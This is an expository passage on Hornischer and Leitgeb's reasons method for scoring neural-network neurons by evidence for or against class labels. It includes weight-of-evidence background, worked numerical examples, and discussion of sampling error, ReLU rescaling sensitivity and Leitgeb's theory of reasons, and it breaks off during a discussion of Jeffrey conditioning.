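# Scoring individual neurons by the evidence they give for and against class labels

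## Neurons, class labels and what counts as evidence

A neural network classifier is a computer model that assigns each input, such as an image, one of a fixed set of class labels. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs a single number, called its activation, which feeds into later layers. Nobody designs the neurons of a trained network individually, so it is rarely obvious how a given neuron's activations relate to the labels.

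We can describe a neuron by a profile with one number per class label, positive if the neuron's activity is evidence for the label and negative if it is evidence against. The most explicit version of this idea comes from Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*. Their "reasons method" treats activations as reasons for belief, as black clouds are a reason to expect rain, and computes how strongly a neuron's activity counts for or against each label. These numbers make up the neuron's strength profile. Hornischer and Leitgeb posted the paper as a preprint on 20 May 2025, and Hornischer's website still listed it as unpublished in April 2026.

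### The digit classifier

The preprint's first test case is a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The class labels are the digits 0 to 9. The network follows LeNet, a classic design of the 1990s for this task, and has these parts:

- a convolutional layer, which slides 32 small filters across the image. At each position a filter multiplies the 3 × 3 block of pixels under it by nine weights and adds up the products, so that each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs;
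- another convolutional layer, which applies 64 filters to those maps;
- a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, after which the network strings all remaining values into one long list;
- a hidden layer of 128 neurons, each of which takes in the whole list;
- ten output neurons, one per digit.

During training, the network also randomly sets to zero a quarter of the values after pooling and half of those after the hidden layer. This is a common precaution against memorising the training images. After 20 passes through the training set, the network labels more than 99% of the test images correctly.

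A neuron in the hidden layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. The usual function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), gives an example with three incoming activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 outputs about 0.67. Another neuron, with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a sum of about −3 from the same activations and outputs zero. Hornischer and Leitgeb list a ReLU in the digit classifier only after the hidden layer, so the 128 neurons in that layer never have a negative activation. They can still have a negative strength for a label, because a strength compares a neuron's activations on different inputs.

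Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. Feucht and Bau note that some call a convolutional filter's entire map one neuron, while others call the map a channel and each position in it a neuron. If a neuron outputs a single number per input, each position is a separate neuron. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of work on language models, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use the word for any single dimension of any component's output. By that definition, one layer of the language model BERT (in its base size) has 768 neurons.

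The ten output neurons produce one score per digit, called a logit. Logits can be any size and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

probability of class *i* = e^(logit of *i*) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

For three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The digit classifier ends in a log-softmax, which outputs the logarithms of the softmax probabilities and leaves the ranking of the digits unchanged.

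Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than to one recognisable thing, such as a closed loop at the top of the digit. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the prevalence of such neurons led researchers to doubt that the single neuron is the right unit of explanation and to move towards directions in activation space or learned dictionaries of features. A neuron's profile can be positive for both 3 and 7, so it does not require the neuron to have only one meaning. Hornischer and Leitgeb present this as an advantage of their method, since the same reason can support several propositions. However, a profile does not show what, if anything, the 3s and 7s that excite the neuron have in common.

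### Odds and weight of evidence

Probability theory has an exact account of how much a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis, and it uses odds. If *p* is the probability of a hypothesis, then

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

so that a probability of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 1/2, and a probability of 9/10 to odds of 9. Alan Turing relied on this arithmetic in his codebreaking during the Second World War. His wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition, 2015) explains it with an example about causes of death, whose figures he expected to be badly wrong. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two thirds of those men die in their beds, and that only a quarter of all other men do. A certain man died in his bed. Did he die of heart failure?

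Before we take into account that the person died in bed, the odds of heart failure are 1/4, a probability of 20%. The probability of a death in bed is 2/3 if the cause was heart failure and 1/4 otherwise, so it is 2/3 ÷ 1/4 = 8/3 times as probable with heart failure. Turing called this ratio the factor in favour of the theory. Multiplying the old odds by this factor gives new odds of 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3, a probability of 40%. The evidence favours heart failure, but some other cause remains more likely. In the same way, a neuron's activation can favour the label 3 on an image that is still more likely to show an 8.

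Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the man's log odds start at −1.39, the bed adds 0.98, and they end at −0.41. The amount added is the weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, spent much of his later career promoting the concept. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces the name to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good explained why the rise in probability is a poor measure of evidence. Raising a hypothesis's probability from 1/2 to 3/4 multiplies its odds by three, but no finite factor is enough to produce the same-sized rise from 3/4 to certainty.

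Weights of evidence from several observations can be added only if the observations are independent. In Turing's example, the investigator also learns that the man's father died of heart failure and that his bedroom was on the ground floor. With the factors Turing assumed for these facts, the odds rise to about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. This sum is valid only if the three facts are independent of one another among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who did not. Good states this condition as a theorem in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. Neurons in the same layer will seldom meet the condition, because they all respond to the same image.

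Softmax is closely connected with this arithmetic, because adding 1 to the logit of a class, while the other logits stay the same, adds exactly 1 to the log odds that the network gives that class and so multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Hornischer and Leitgeb's strengths are also logarithmic, since each is half the logarithm of a factor that changes the odds of a label. They report, for example, that one neuron in the digit classifier has a strength of 2.36 for the digit 3, which corresponds to a factor of about 112. Turing obtained his factors by comparing how probable an observation is under two hypotheses, but Hornischer and Leitgeb do not obtain theirs this way.

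### Support, inference and use

An activation can be evidence for a class in at least three senses, and a score that captures one may miss the others.

One can read the activation directly as support. A high activation on an input is then strong support for that input, and a label gains support when the inputs that carry it tend to have high activations. The reasons method does this for labelled inputs, each an image paired with its correct digit. Hornischer and Leitgeb treat the neuron's activation on an image as a measure of how strongly the neuron supports that image and its label. They defend this interpretation with a philosophical theory of what reasons are.

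An observer who cannot see the image but can see one neuron's activation can still calculate a weight of evidence, provided they know from past records how often each value occurs with each digit. The calculation is the same as Turing's, and likelihood-ratio scores are based on this idea. The size of the activation doesn't matter in itself, so a zero can be as informative as a large value if it occurs mostly with one digit.

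Finally, how later layers use the activation depends on the neuron's outgoing weights and on what the rest of the network computes. The most direct way to find out is an intervention, in which we set the activation to another value and see whether the output changes.

The following invented neuron in the digit classifier's hidden layer shows how far the three can diverge. It has only three possible activations, to keep the arithmetic simple.

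| Activation | Share of images of a 3 | Share of images of other digits | Factor in favour of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45% | 1/9 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 5% | 45% | 1/9 |

When the neuron is read as support, it provides almost no evidence about the digit 3. Its average activation is 1 both on images of a 3 and on all other images. The reasons method gives extra weight to high activations, which occur mostly with other digits, so the strength for 3 is slightly negative, at about −0.17.

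An observer would find the same neuron very useful. If all ten digits are equally common, the odds of a 3 start at 1 to 9. An activation of 1 raises them to even, and an activation of 0 or 2 lowers them to 1 to 81. An intermediate response is therefore the best evidence for a 3, and the neuron's strongest response is evidence against it.

The table does not show how the network uses the neuron. The hidden layer feeds straight into the logits, so the neuron adds its activation times an outgoing weight to each of them. If its ten outgoing weights are all zero, it has no effect on any answer, however much an observer could learn from it. If its weight towards the logit of 3 is 1 and the others are zero, an activation of 2 multiplies the network's odds for a 3 by about 7.4, on just those images where an observer would conclude that the digit is probably something else. Training would tend to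 remove this second arrangement unless other neurons compensated for it. The table is identical in both cases, and no score computed only from this neuron's activations and the correct labels could distinguish the two cases.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a tiny network that adds three numbers to show precisely the difference between what an observer can infer from a unit and what the network uses. Of the network's three internal units, one holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and the last holds the total. The output weights pass on only the total, so an observer could read the first two units perfectly even though changing them would not affect the output.

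This also happens in trained networks, not only in ones built to demonstrate it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each, plus an extra list, the CLS token, from which it computes its answer. They trained it to count black shapes on a grid, and it made no errors. To measure what an observer could infer, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover the count from the activations at one location. To measure what the network used, they copied activations from one image's run into another's and checked whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that token did not change the answer until the final layers. The patches that contained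 shapes showed the reverse. Replacing them in the middle layers could change the answer, although the probes recovered little from them. By the final layers, the probes did well on these patches, but replacing them had no effect. These results concern whole lists of activations in one synthetic task, so they show that the mismatch between what probes recover and what the network uses can be large, but not how common it is among single neurons.

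*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for features found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

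The most direct evidence about individual neurons comes from Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021). They ranked the 768 neurons in several layers of a multilingual version of BERT by their relevance to grammatical properties such as number and gender, across nine languages. Two of their three rankings came from trained probes, and the third only compared each neuron's average activation between labels. When they modified the top-ranked neurons, they found that the model used the neurons chosen by comparing averages more than those chosen by either probe-based ranking, even though comparing averages did not do best at the probing task. The neurons that encoded a property overlapped with the neurons the model used for it, but they were not the same. This is mildly encouraging for the reasons method, which also compares activations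 between labels without training a probe. But Antverg and Belinkov's ranking ignores whether a neuron's activation is higher or lower for a given label, and that sign is half of what a strength profile is meant to supply.

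## How a neuron's strength profile is computed

We can compute a strength profile from a trained network and a set of labelled inputs using arithmetic, without any further training or looking at the network's weights.

### From activations to strengths

For a single neuron, Hornischer and Leitgeb's calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a set of labelled inputs, such as images of digits.
2. Run the network on every image and record the neuron's activation. The resulting list of numbers, one per image, is the neuron's reasons vector.
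3. Give each labelled input a prior probability. Hornischer and Leitgeb use a uniform prior, so with 1,024 images each has a probability of 1/1,024.
4. Multiply each probability by e^(activation), and then divide all the products by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
5. For each label, add up the probabilities of the inputs that carry it, before and after step 4. Convert both sums to odds, divide the new odds by the old odds, and take half the natural logarithm of the result.

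The prior represents the beliefs of someone who knows that an image comes from the set but has no idea which one it is. The reasons vector shifts these beliefs towards the images on which the neuron is most active. If its activation is 1 higher on one image than on another, the odds of the first image against the second are multiplied by about 2.7. The calculation uses the neuron's activations on all the images together, without anyone observing its activation on the unknown image, whereas Turing's investigator learns a fact about one particular man and asks how he died.

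With a uniform prior, step 4 is a softmax over one neuron's activations on 1,024 images, whereas the classifier's softmax is over the ten logits for a single image.

We can write the calculation in symbols. Let *b*(*k*) be the prior probability of labelled input *k*, let *x*(*k*) be the neuron's activation on it, and let *A* be the set of inputs with the label of interest. Then

new probability of *k* = e^*x*(*k*) · *b*(*k*) / (sum of e^*x*(*j*) · *b*(*j*) over all inputs *j*)

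strength for *A* = ½ log (new odds of *A* / old odds of *A*)

The strength is defined only if the prior probability of *A* is strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a set that contains only 3s gives no strength for the digit 3, because there are no other digits to compare the 3s with.

The formula has a simpler form. The new odds of *A* are the new probability of *A* divided by the new probability of all other inputs. Both contain the total from step 4, which therefore cancels, and this leaves

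new odds of *A* = (sum of e^*x* · *b* over *A*) / (sum of e^*x* · *b* over the rest)

The old odds are *b*(*A*) / *b*(rest). When we divide the new odds by the old, we can pair each sum with the prior probability of the inputs it covers:

new odds / old odds = [(sum of e^*x* · *b* over *A*) / *b*(*A*)] / [(sum of e^*x* · *b* over the rest) / *b*(rest)]

Each square bracket is now a weighted average of e^*x*, with the prior supplying the weights. Under a uniform prior the weights are equal, so

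strength for *A* = ½ log (mean of e^*x* over inputs in *A* / mean of e^*x* over the rest)

In practice we can therefore skip the probabilities and compare two averages.

The factor of ½ sets the unit of strength. Hornischer and Leitgeb define the elementary reason for a label as the vector that has 1 for every input with the label and −1 for every other input. This vector multiplies the odds of the label by e / e^(−1) = e². The logarithm of e² is 2, so halving it gives the elementary reason a strength of 1. The choice of e^(activation) as the multiplier comes from the theory of reasons. In *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, Leitgeb proposes axioms under which the ratio of new to old odds is a function of the strengths of reasons.

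The logarithm of the mean of e^*x* is a kind of average activation, which we can call a soft average. It lies between the ordinary mean and the largest value because exponentiation gives extra weight to high activations. A strength is half the difference between two soft averages, one for the inputs with the label and one for all the others.

### An example with eight images

Suppose the set contains two images each of the digits 3, 5, 8 and 1, and a neuron has the following activations on them.

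| Digit | Activations | e^*x* | Mean of e^*x* for the digit | Mean of e^*x* for the other six images | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 1 | 7.39, 2.72 | 5.05 | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1, 0.5 | 2.72, 1.65 | 2.18 | 2.46 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 0, 0.5 | 1.00, 1.65 | 1.32 | 2.75 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.85 | −0.52 |

To compute the strength for 3 by the long route, we start each image at a probability of 1/8. The eight values of e^*x* add up to 19.12, so the 3 with an activation of 2 ends with a probability of 7.39 / 19.12, or 38.6%, and the other 3 ends with 14.2%. Their combined probability rises from 25% to about 52.9%, which raises their odds from 1/3 to about 1.12, a factor of 3.36. The strength is half the logarithm of this factor, or 0.61. The short route gives the same factor as 5.05 / 1.50.

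The neuron's strength for the digit 5 is slightly negative, and the probability of a 5 falls from 25% to 22.8%. This may look wrong, because the neuron's average activation is 0.75 on the 5s and only 0.58 on the other six images. It also responds more to 5s than to 8s or 1s.

The reason is that the comparison group for the 5s includes the 3s. One of the 3s has an activation of 2 and supplies half of the total of e^*x* for the six images that are not 5s. It lifts their soft average to 0.90, above the 0.78 of the 5s, although their ordinary average is lower than that of the 5s. Without the two 3s, the strength for 5 would be about 0.32. The neuron favours 5 over 8 and over 1, but the formula compares 5 with the mixture of 3s, 8s and 1s, which the neuron does not favour 5 over.

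A strength is positive exactly when the label's mean of e^*x* is above the mean for the whole set, which is 2.39 in this example. The mean for the whole set is an average of the labels' means, so every profile contains both positive and negative strengths unless all of them are zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every image of nine digits and 0 on every image of the tenth, with equal numbers of each digit. Its strength is −0.5 for the tenth digit and about 0.04 for each of the others. Describing this neuron as evidence against the tenth digit is more informative than naming the digit with the highest strength.

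We can also infer little from a negative strength about how active the neuron is on that digit. The neuron in the table has a negative strength for both 1 and 5, although it is silent on both 1s and fairly active on both 5s.

### Constants, frequencies and large values

Adding the same constant *c* to all of a neuron's activations leaves its profile unchanged, because this multiplies every e^*x* by e^*c*, and that factor cancels when we divide one mean by the other. A neuron that alternates between 100 and 101 has the same strengths as one that alternates between 0 and 1 on the same images. An activation of zero therefore has no special role in a strength, even though a zero from a ReLU neuron seems to mean that the neuron is off.

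Hornischer and Leitgeb also offer a logical interpretation in which zero does matter. A neuron represents the proposition that consists of all the labelled inputs on which its activation is positive. For the neuron in the table, this set contains both 3s, both 5s and one of the 8s. If we add 1 to every activation, the set grows to include all eight images and the proposition becomes trivially true, but the strengths don't change.

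Programmers can use the same property to keep e^*x* from exceeding what a computer's standard 32-bit numbers can hold, which happens once *x* passes about 88. They first subtract the neuron's largest activation from all of its activations, which makes the largest exponent zero without changing the result. As further precautions, Hornischer and Leitgeb normalise the summed reasons vector of the input layer before they use it, and they prefer a design with batch normalisation for a network that predicts incomes. Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a standard range during training. Unlike subtraction, dividing the activations by a constant changes the strengths.

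The strength for a label depends on how common the other labels are in the set, but not on how common that label is, since the formula averages over the label's inputs. Suppose we add six more images of a 1 to the eight, again with activations of 0. The strength for 1 stays at −0.52, because neither of the two means in its formula has changed. But the added images lower the mean activation of the comparison group for every other digit. The strength for 3 rises from 0.61 to 0.70, and the strength for 5 changes sign, from −0.06 to 0.12, even though the network and its response to the 5s have not changed.

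Class imbalance is a minor concern with MNIST, where the digits are about equally common. With a very uneven dataset, a profile computed under a uniform prior over inputs would partly reflect which classes have the most examples. We can correct for this by choosing a prior that gives every label the same total probability and divides it equally among that label's inputs.

High activations affect the strengths much more than they affect an ordinary average. If the image with an activation of 2 in the table had an activation of 3 instead, the strength for 3 would rise from 0.61 to 1.01, and the strength for 5 would fall from −0.06 to −0.37. In an extreme case, a neuron has an activation of 10 on one of a label's 100 images and is silent on the other 99 and on all images of other labels. Its strength for the label is then about 2.7, which is higher than the 2.36 that Hornischer and Leitgeb give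 as an example from the digit classifier. Without that one image, the strength would be zero.

However, a neuron's strength cannot exceed half the distance between its highest and lowest activations, because the mean of e^*x* over any group lies between the smallest and largest e^*x* in the whole set. For example, a neuron with a strength of 2.36 must have two activations at least 4.72 apart.

If activations follow a normal distribution, the formula separates into two terms. For a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*, the mean of e^*x* is e^(*m* + *v*/2). When this holds both for the inputs with a label and for the rest,

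strength = ½ (difference of means) + ¼ (difference of variances)

Because of the second term, a neuron can have a clear strength for a label even if its average response is the same for every label. If its activations have a variance of 4 on images of a 3 and a variance of 1 on other images, the strength for 3 is 0.75. More variable activations include more high values, and these raise the strength more than the low ones reduce it.

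Real activations are rarely normally distributed, because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for many inputs and the comparison group mixes nine digits. The formula is still a good approximation when the activations have a small spread. For example, the invented neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 2 had the same average on 3s as on other digits, but a variance of 0.1 on 3s and 0.9 on the others. The formula gives it a strength of −0.2, close to the exact −0.17.

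### Choosing the inputs

Hornischer and Leitgeb call the choice of inputs the main conceptual choice in their method. For the digit classifier, they draw 1,024 images, about 100 per digit, from the MNIST test set so that the network has not trained on them. They use 1,024 because the underlying theory works with sets whose size is a power of two, but the formula gives a result for a set of any size.

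The labels are the correct digits rather than the network's answers. For a network with an accuracy above 99%, this makes almost no difference to which images count as 3s. A weak classifier's answers could differ a great deal from the correct digits, and a neuron that causes its mistakes would then have a low strength for the digits it leads the network to choose. The formula works equally well with the network's answers as labels, and Hornischer and Leitgeb use those to compare how a network treats men and women when predicting incomes.

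An input can also be labeled with more than its digit. Hornischer and Leitgeb suggest recording who wrote the digit, when and where they wrote it, or which digit they meant to write, since someone may mean a 1 but write what looks like a 7. Each addition lets us compute strengths for further propositions from the same activations. The dataset must contain this extra information, because the method cannot discover unrecorded categories.

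The number of inputs needed depends on how widely the activations vary. Suppose a neuron's activations on the images of one digit follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 images, the typical error in the mean of e^*x* is about 13% of its true value, which shifts the strength by about 0.07. If the standard deviation is 2, the typical error with 100 images is about 73%, and reducing it to 13% takes more than 3,000 images. For an ordinary average, doubling the standard deviation requires only four times as many images for the same precision. Most small samples miss the rare images with very high activations and give a mean of e^*x* that is too low, while a few include one and give a mean that is far too high.

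Researchers have worked out how large the errors can be for several other neuron scores. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied methods that look for the concept that best matches a neuron. They derived limits on how far a score from a sample can be from the score on the full population of inputs. One of their scores is accuracy, the share of inputs on which an on-or-off version of the neuron agrees with the label. Another is AUROC, the probability that a random image with the label activates the neuron more than a random image without it. For a sample of *n* images and a label that covers a share *r* of them, the errors stay within these limits with 95% probability:

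- accuracy: √(3.69 / 2*n*)
- AUROC: √(3.69 / (2*r*(1 − *r*)*n*))

With 1,024 images, a tenth of which have the label, the limits are about 0.04 and 0.14. The limit for AUROC is wider because it depends on the number of images with the label as well as the total. If only one image in a thousand had the label, the limit for AUROC would exceed 1 and so guarantee nothing.

These guarantees do not apply to strengths. Accuracy and AUROC are both computed by counting cases, each of which contributes at most 1. But e^*x* has no upper limit, so a similar guarantee for a strength would have to assume a maximum activation for the neuron, and the resulting bound would grow exponentially with that maximum.

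Resampling is a more practical check. Yan and colleagues drew 100 new sets of images at random from the original set, with replacement, so some images appeared several times and others not at all. They ran two existing concept-matching methods, NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect, on each new set for neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The concepts from NetDissect varied less between sets than those from CLIP-Dissect. The same procedure would suit strengths well because the activations are already saved, so the network does not need to be run again.

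Resampling the eight images could change the sign of the strength for 5. Suppose a new set contains the same six images of a 5, an 8 or a 1, but both of its 3s are copies of the image with an activation of 1. The strength for 3 is then 0.30 and the strength for 5 is 0.13. If both 3s are instead copies of the image with an activation of 2, the strengths are 0.80 and −0.20. A report of the profile should therefore say that the neuron is evidence for a 3, but that the sign for 5 is uncertain.

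Resampling can also test a selection of neurons, such as the 20 with the highest strengths for a digit. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) does this for neurons that researchers have linked to false statements by language models. It repeats the selection on at least five resampled training sets and measures the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number in at least one of them.

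Hornischer and Leitgeb do not report such a test. Under the heading of statistical robustness, they compare three digit classifiers that they trained from different random starting points. The hidden neurons with high strengths for the digit 3 differed between networks, while the output neurons had the same general pattern in all three. This comparison varies the network, so it does not measure how much a single neuron's profile would change with a different set of 1,024 images. They also computed the profiles from training images instead of test images, which gave higher strengths but the same general pattern.

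The problem is likely to be worse for small categories. In an experiment with a language model, Hornischer and Leitgeb used 1,024 sentences from film reviews but counted only the 25 most positive as positive. One sentence with an unusually high activation can shift a mean over 25 sentences about four times as much as a mean over 100.

### What the calculation costs

The network has to process each input only once, because a single forward pass produces the activations of all its neurons. We can then compute strengths for any number of labels from the stored activations. Even the larger layers are manageable for a modern computer. For example, if the 3 × 3 filters in the first layer of the digit classifier stay within the 28 × 28 image, each has 26 × 26 positions, so the layer's 32 filters make up 21,632 neurons. Their reasons vectors for 1,024 images contain about 22 million numbers.

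Hornischer and Leitgeb ran all their experiments on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory. Most took less than 20 minutes, and a few took a couple of hours. They contrast this with sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train before researchers can interpret anything. The comparison is fair on computing time, but the reasons method needs a label for every input, while a sparse autoencoder can learn its features without labels.

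The calculation takes little compute, partly because it uses only activations and labels, not gradients or weights. This is also why the method works on so many kinds of network, since almost all of them have activations.

### Doubling the activations

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a constant changes some of its strengths more than others. The following table gives the strengths for the eight images when we halve the activations, leave them unchanged, or double them.

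| Digit | Activations halved | Original activations | Activations doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| 8 | −0.15 | −0.36 | −0.95 |
| 1 | −0.23 | −0.52 | −1.27 |

Doubling the activations roughly doubles the strength for 3, but it makes the strength for 5 almost seven times as large. Halving them turns the strength for 5 positive. The strengths do not all change in proportion because, in the formula for normal distributions, doubling the activations doubles the difference of means but quadruples the difference of variances. If the two terms have opposite signs, a change of scale can reverse the sign of the strength.

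As the activations shrink towards zero, the soft average turns into an ordinary average, and the sign of each strength depends only on whether the label's mean activation is above or below that of the rest. As the activations grow, the soft average approaches the maximum, and eventually only the label of the image with the highest activation has a positive strength. The 5s have an above-average mean but not the highest activation, so their strength is positive when the activations are small and negative when they are large. What a profile measures therefore depends on the size of the neuron's activations, and may differ between neurons in the same network.

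This problem is more serious because the size of a hidden neuron's activations in a ReLU network can change without changing what the network computes. Doubling the input of a ReLU always doubles its output, so if we double a hidden neuron's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to its weighted sum), all its activations double. If we also halve its outgoing weights, the next layer receives exactly what it received before.

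In the digit classifier, suppose the neuron from the table has a weight of 0.6 towards the logit of 3. On the first image, it adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to that logit. After the change, it adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Its contribution to each of the ten logits stays the same on every image, so the network gives the same answers with the same probabilities. But the neuron's strength for 3 rises from 0.61 to 1.23, and its strength for 5 falls from −0.06 to −0.40.

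The fact about ReLU networks is well known. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves it for every neuron in a fully connected ReLU network and every positive factor. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general condition that multiplying the activation function's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number. It also describes reordering the neurons within a layer, which likewise leaves the network's function unchanged. Unlike rescaling, reordering does not alter strength profiles, because each neuron keeps its own.

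Each neuron can have its own factor, so we can choose 128 factors independently for the hidden layer of the digit classifier. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) groups together all the networks that we can reach from one another by rescaling neurons, and every network in a group computes the same function. A neuron's strengths all approach zero as its factor does, so we could push any neuron to the bottom of a ranking by strength. Many of Hornischer and Leitgeb's experiments use such a ranking to pick the 20 hidden neurons with the strongest evidence for or against a digit, and then change their activations. In a rescaled copy of the network, these could be 20 different neurons.

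*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how much rescaling can distort another score that depends on the size of activations. The score is the variance of a neuron's activations, and one method of pruning, which shrinks a network by removing the neurons that matter least, removes those with the lowest variance. Asiaee took a small image classifier with 256 neurons in its last hidden layer, multiplied each neuron's activations by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. No logit changed by more than 0.00001. But the halves of the neurons that the method kept before and after the rescaling had a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.35, compared with about 0.33 for two halves chosen at random. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the similarity was still only 0.37.

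Asiaee also tested a score that multiplies the variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. The rescaling cancels out in this product, so the score selected exactly the same neurons every time. The experiment did not include strength profiles, and factors of 100 are much larger than the differences we should expect between two ordinary training runs. But any score meant to describe what a network computes should be the same for two networks that give the same output for every input and differ only in how they store their weights.

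The scale of a trained neuron may contain information about how the network learned, because training produced it. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a neuron changes how fast its incoming weights learn relative to its outgoing ones, so two rescaled copies of a network would usually diverge if we continued to train them. Its proof that rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged assumes there are no normalisation layers, and the digit classifier has none. A defender of strength profiles could therefore argue that the scale is not arbitrary, but it does not follow that the scale contains information about how much a neuron favours a label in the finished network.

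The ten output neurons cannot be rescaled without changing the network's probabilities, because they have no outgoing weights that could compensate. Doubling the logits, for example, would make the probabilities more extreme. However, adding the same number to all ten logits of an image leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged. If that number differs from image to image, the strengths can change. Using the activations after log-softmax removes this ambiguity, because they depend only on the probabilities.

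For hidden neurons, the simplest fix is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before computing the strengths. The neuron in the table then has strengths of about 0.94 for 3, −0.22 for 5, −0.66 for 8 and −0.90 for 1, whether the activations are original, halved or doubled. AUROC does not need this fix, because it depends only on the order of the activations. However, standardising would give a neuron that hardly varies strengths as large as those of one that varies a great deal, even if the network barely uses the first. Multiplying activations by outgoing weights would avoid this, but the result would then describe the neuron's contribution to the output rather than its activations alone. Either change would also alter what a strength means. Hornischer and Leitgeb treat an activation of 2 on an image as a reason of strength 2 for that image, which is correct only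 if the network's own scale is the right one.

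## Why activations are treated as reasons and added together

Hornischer and Leitgeb speak of reasons because they want to interpret networks in terms of propositions, such as "this image shows a 3". They take this aim from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it is not enough to know which concepts are active inside an AI system. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has broken out is different from having a war as a goal. Chalmers's long-term proposal is thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

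Hornischer and Leitgeb present their method as a first step in this direction. They hold that having a reason for a proposition is itself an attitude towards it, which an agent must have before it can believe the proposition.

### Leitgeb's theory of reasons

The theory behind the method comes from Leitgeb's article in the philosophy journal *Theoria*. Leitgeb takes reasons to be facts that speak for a belief with a numerical strength, and his axioms describe how a rational agent should respond to them. The theory has four main concepts:

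- A direct reason supports a proposition with a certain strength, regardless of what the agent already believes. Black clouds are a direct reason to expect rain.
- Aggregation combines two reasons, such as black clouds and a weather forecast, into one.
- Updating turns the agent's old probabilities into new ones in response to a reason.
- A doxastic reason supports a proposition relative to the agent's existing beliefs. If you believe that tonight's party depends on the weather, black clouds are a strong reason to think that the hosts will cancel it.

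The strengths in a neuron's profile are doxastic, because they depend on the prior over labelled inputs.

Under one axiom, if one direct reason supports *B* with strength β, another supports *C* with strength γ, and *B* and *C* can both be true, then together they support "*B* and *C*" with strength β + γ. Under another axiom, the ratio of new to old odds is a function of the strengths.

According to Hornischer and Leitgeb, these and the remaining axioms allow only one kind of model, up to a positive constant *c*. In this model, a proposition is a set of possibilities, a reason is a list of numbers with one for each possibility, and we combine reasons by adding their lists. For example, suppose the possibilities are the ten digits. The elementary reason for "the digit is odd" has a 1 for every odd digit and a −1 for every even one. The elementary reason for "the digit is greater than 5" has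 a 1 for 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a −1 for the others. Their sum has a 2 for 7 and 9, which fit both descriptions, a −2 for 0, 2 and 4, which fit neither, and a 0 for the rest.

The update uses an exponential function because updating on two reasons in turn should have the same effect as updating once on their sum. If a reason of strength α multiplies the weight of a possibility by *f*(α), then *f*(α + β) must equal *f*(α) · *f*(β). The only increasing functions with this property are e^(*c*α) for a positive constant *c*.

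Hornischer and Leitgeb set *c* to 1. In the abstract theory this is like choosing a unit of measurement, but a neuron's activations already have numerical values. Setting *c* to 2 would therefore have the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every activation, and could reverse the sign of a strength. The uniqueness result leaves this scale open, and a ReLU network does not settle it either.

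### Jeffrey's rule and Field's version of it

The usual rule for updating probabilities applies when we learn something for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised it to cases in which an experience only makes a proposition *E* more or less probable, such as a glimpse of a blurred digit that seems to contain a closed loop. His rule is

new probability of *A* = (probability of *A* given *E*) × (new probability of *E*) + (probability of *A* given not-*E*) × (new probability of not-*E*)

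Jeffrey's rule does not specify the new probability of *E*. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* points out that this probability should depend on the old one. Someone who already had strong grounds to expect a loop should end up more confident than someone who did not, so we cannot attach a fixed value, such as 80%, to each kind of experience.

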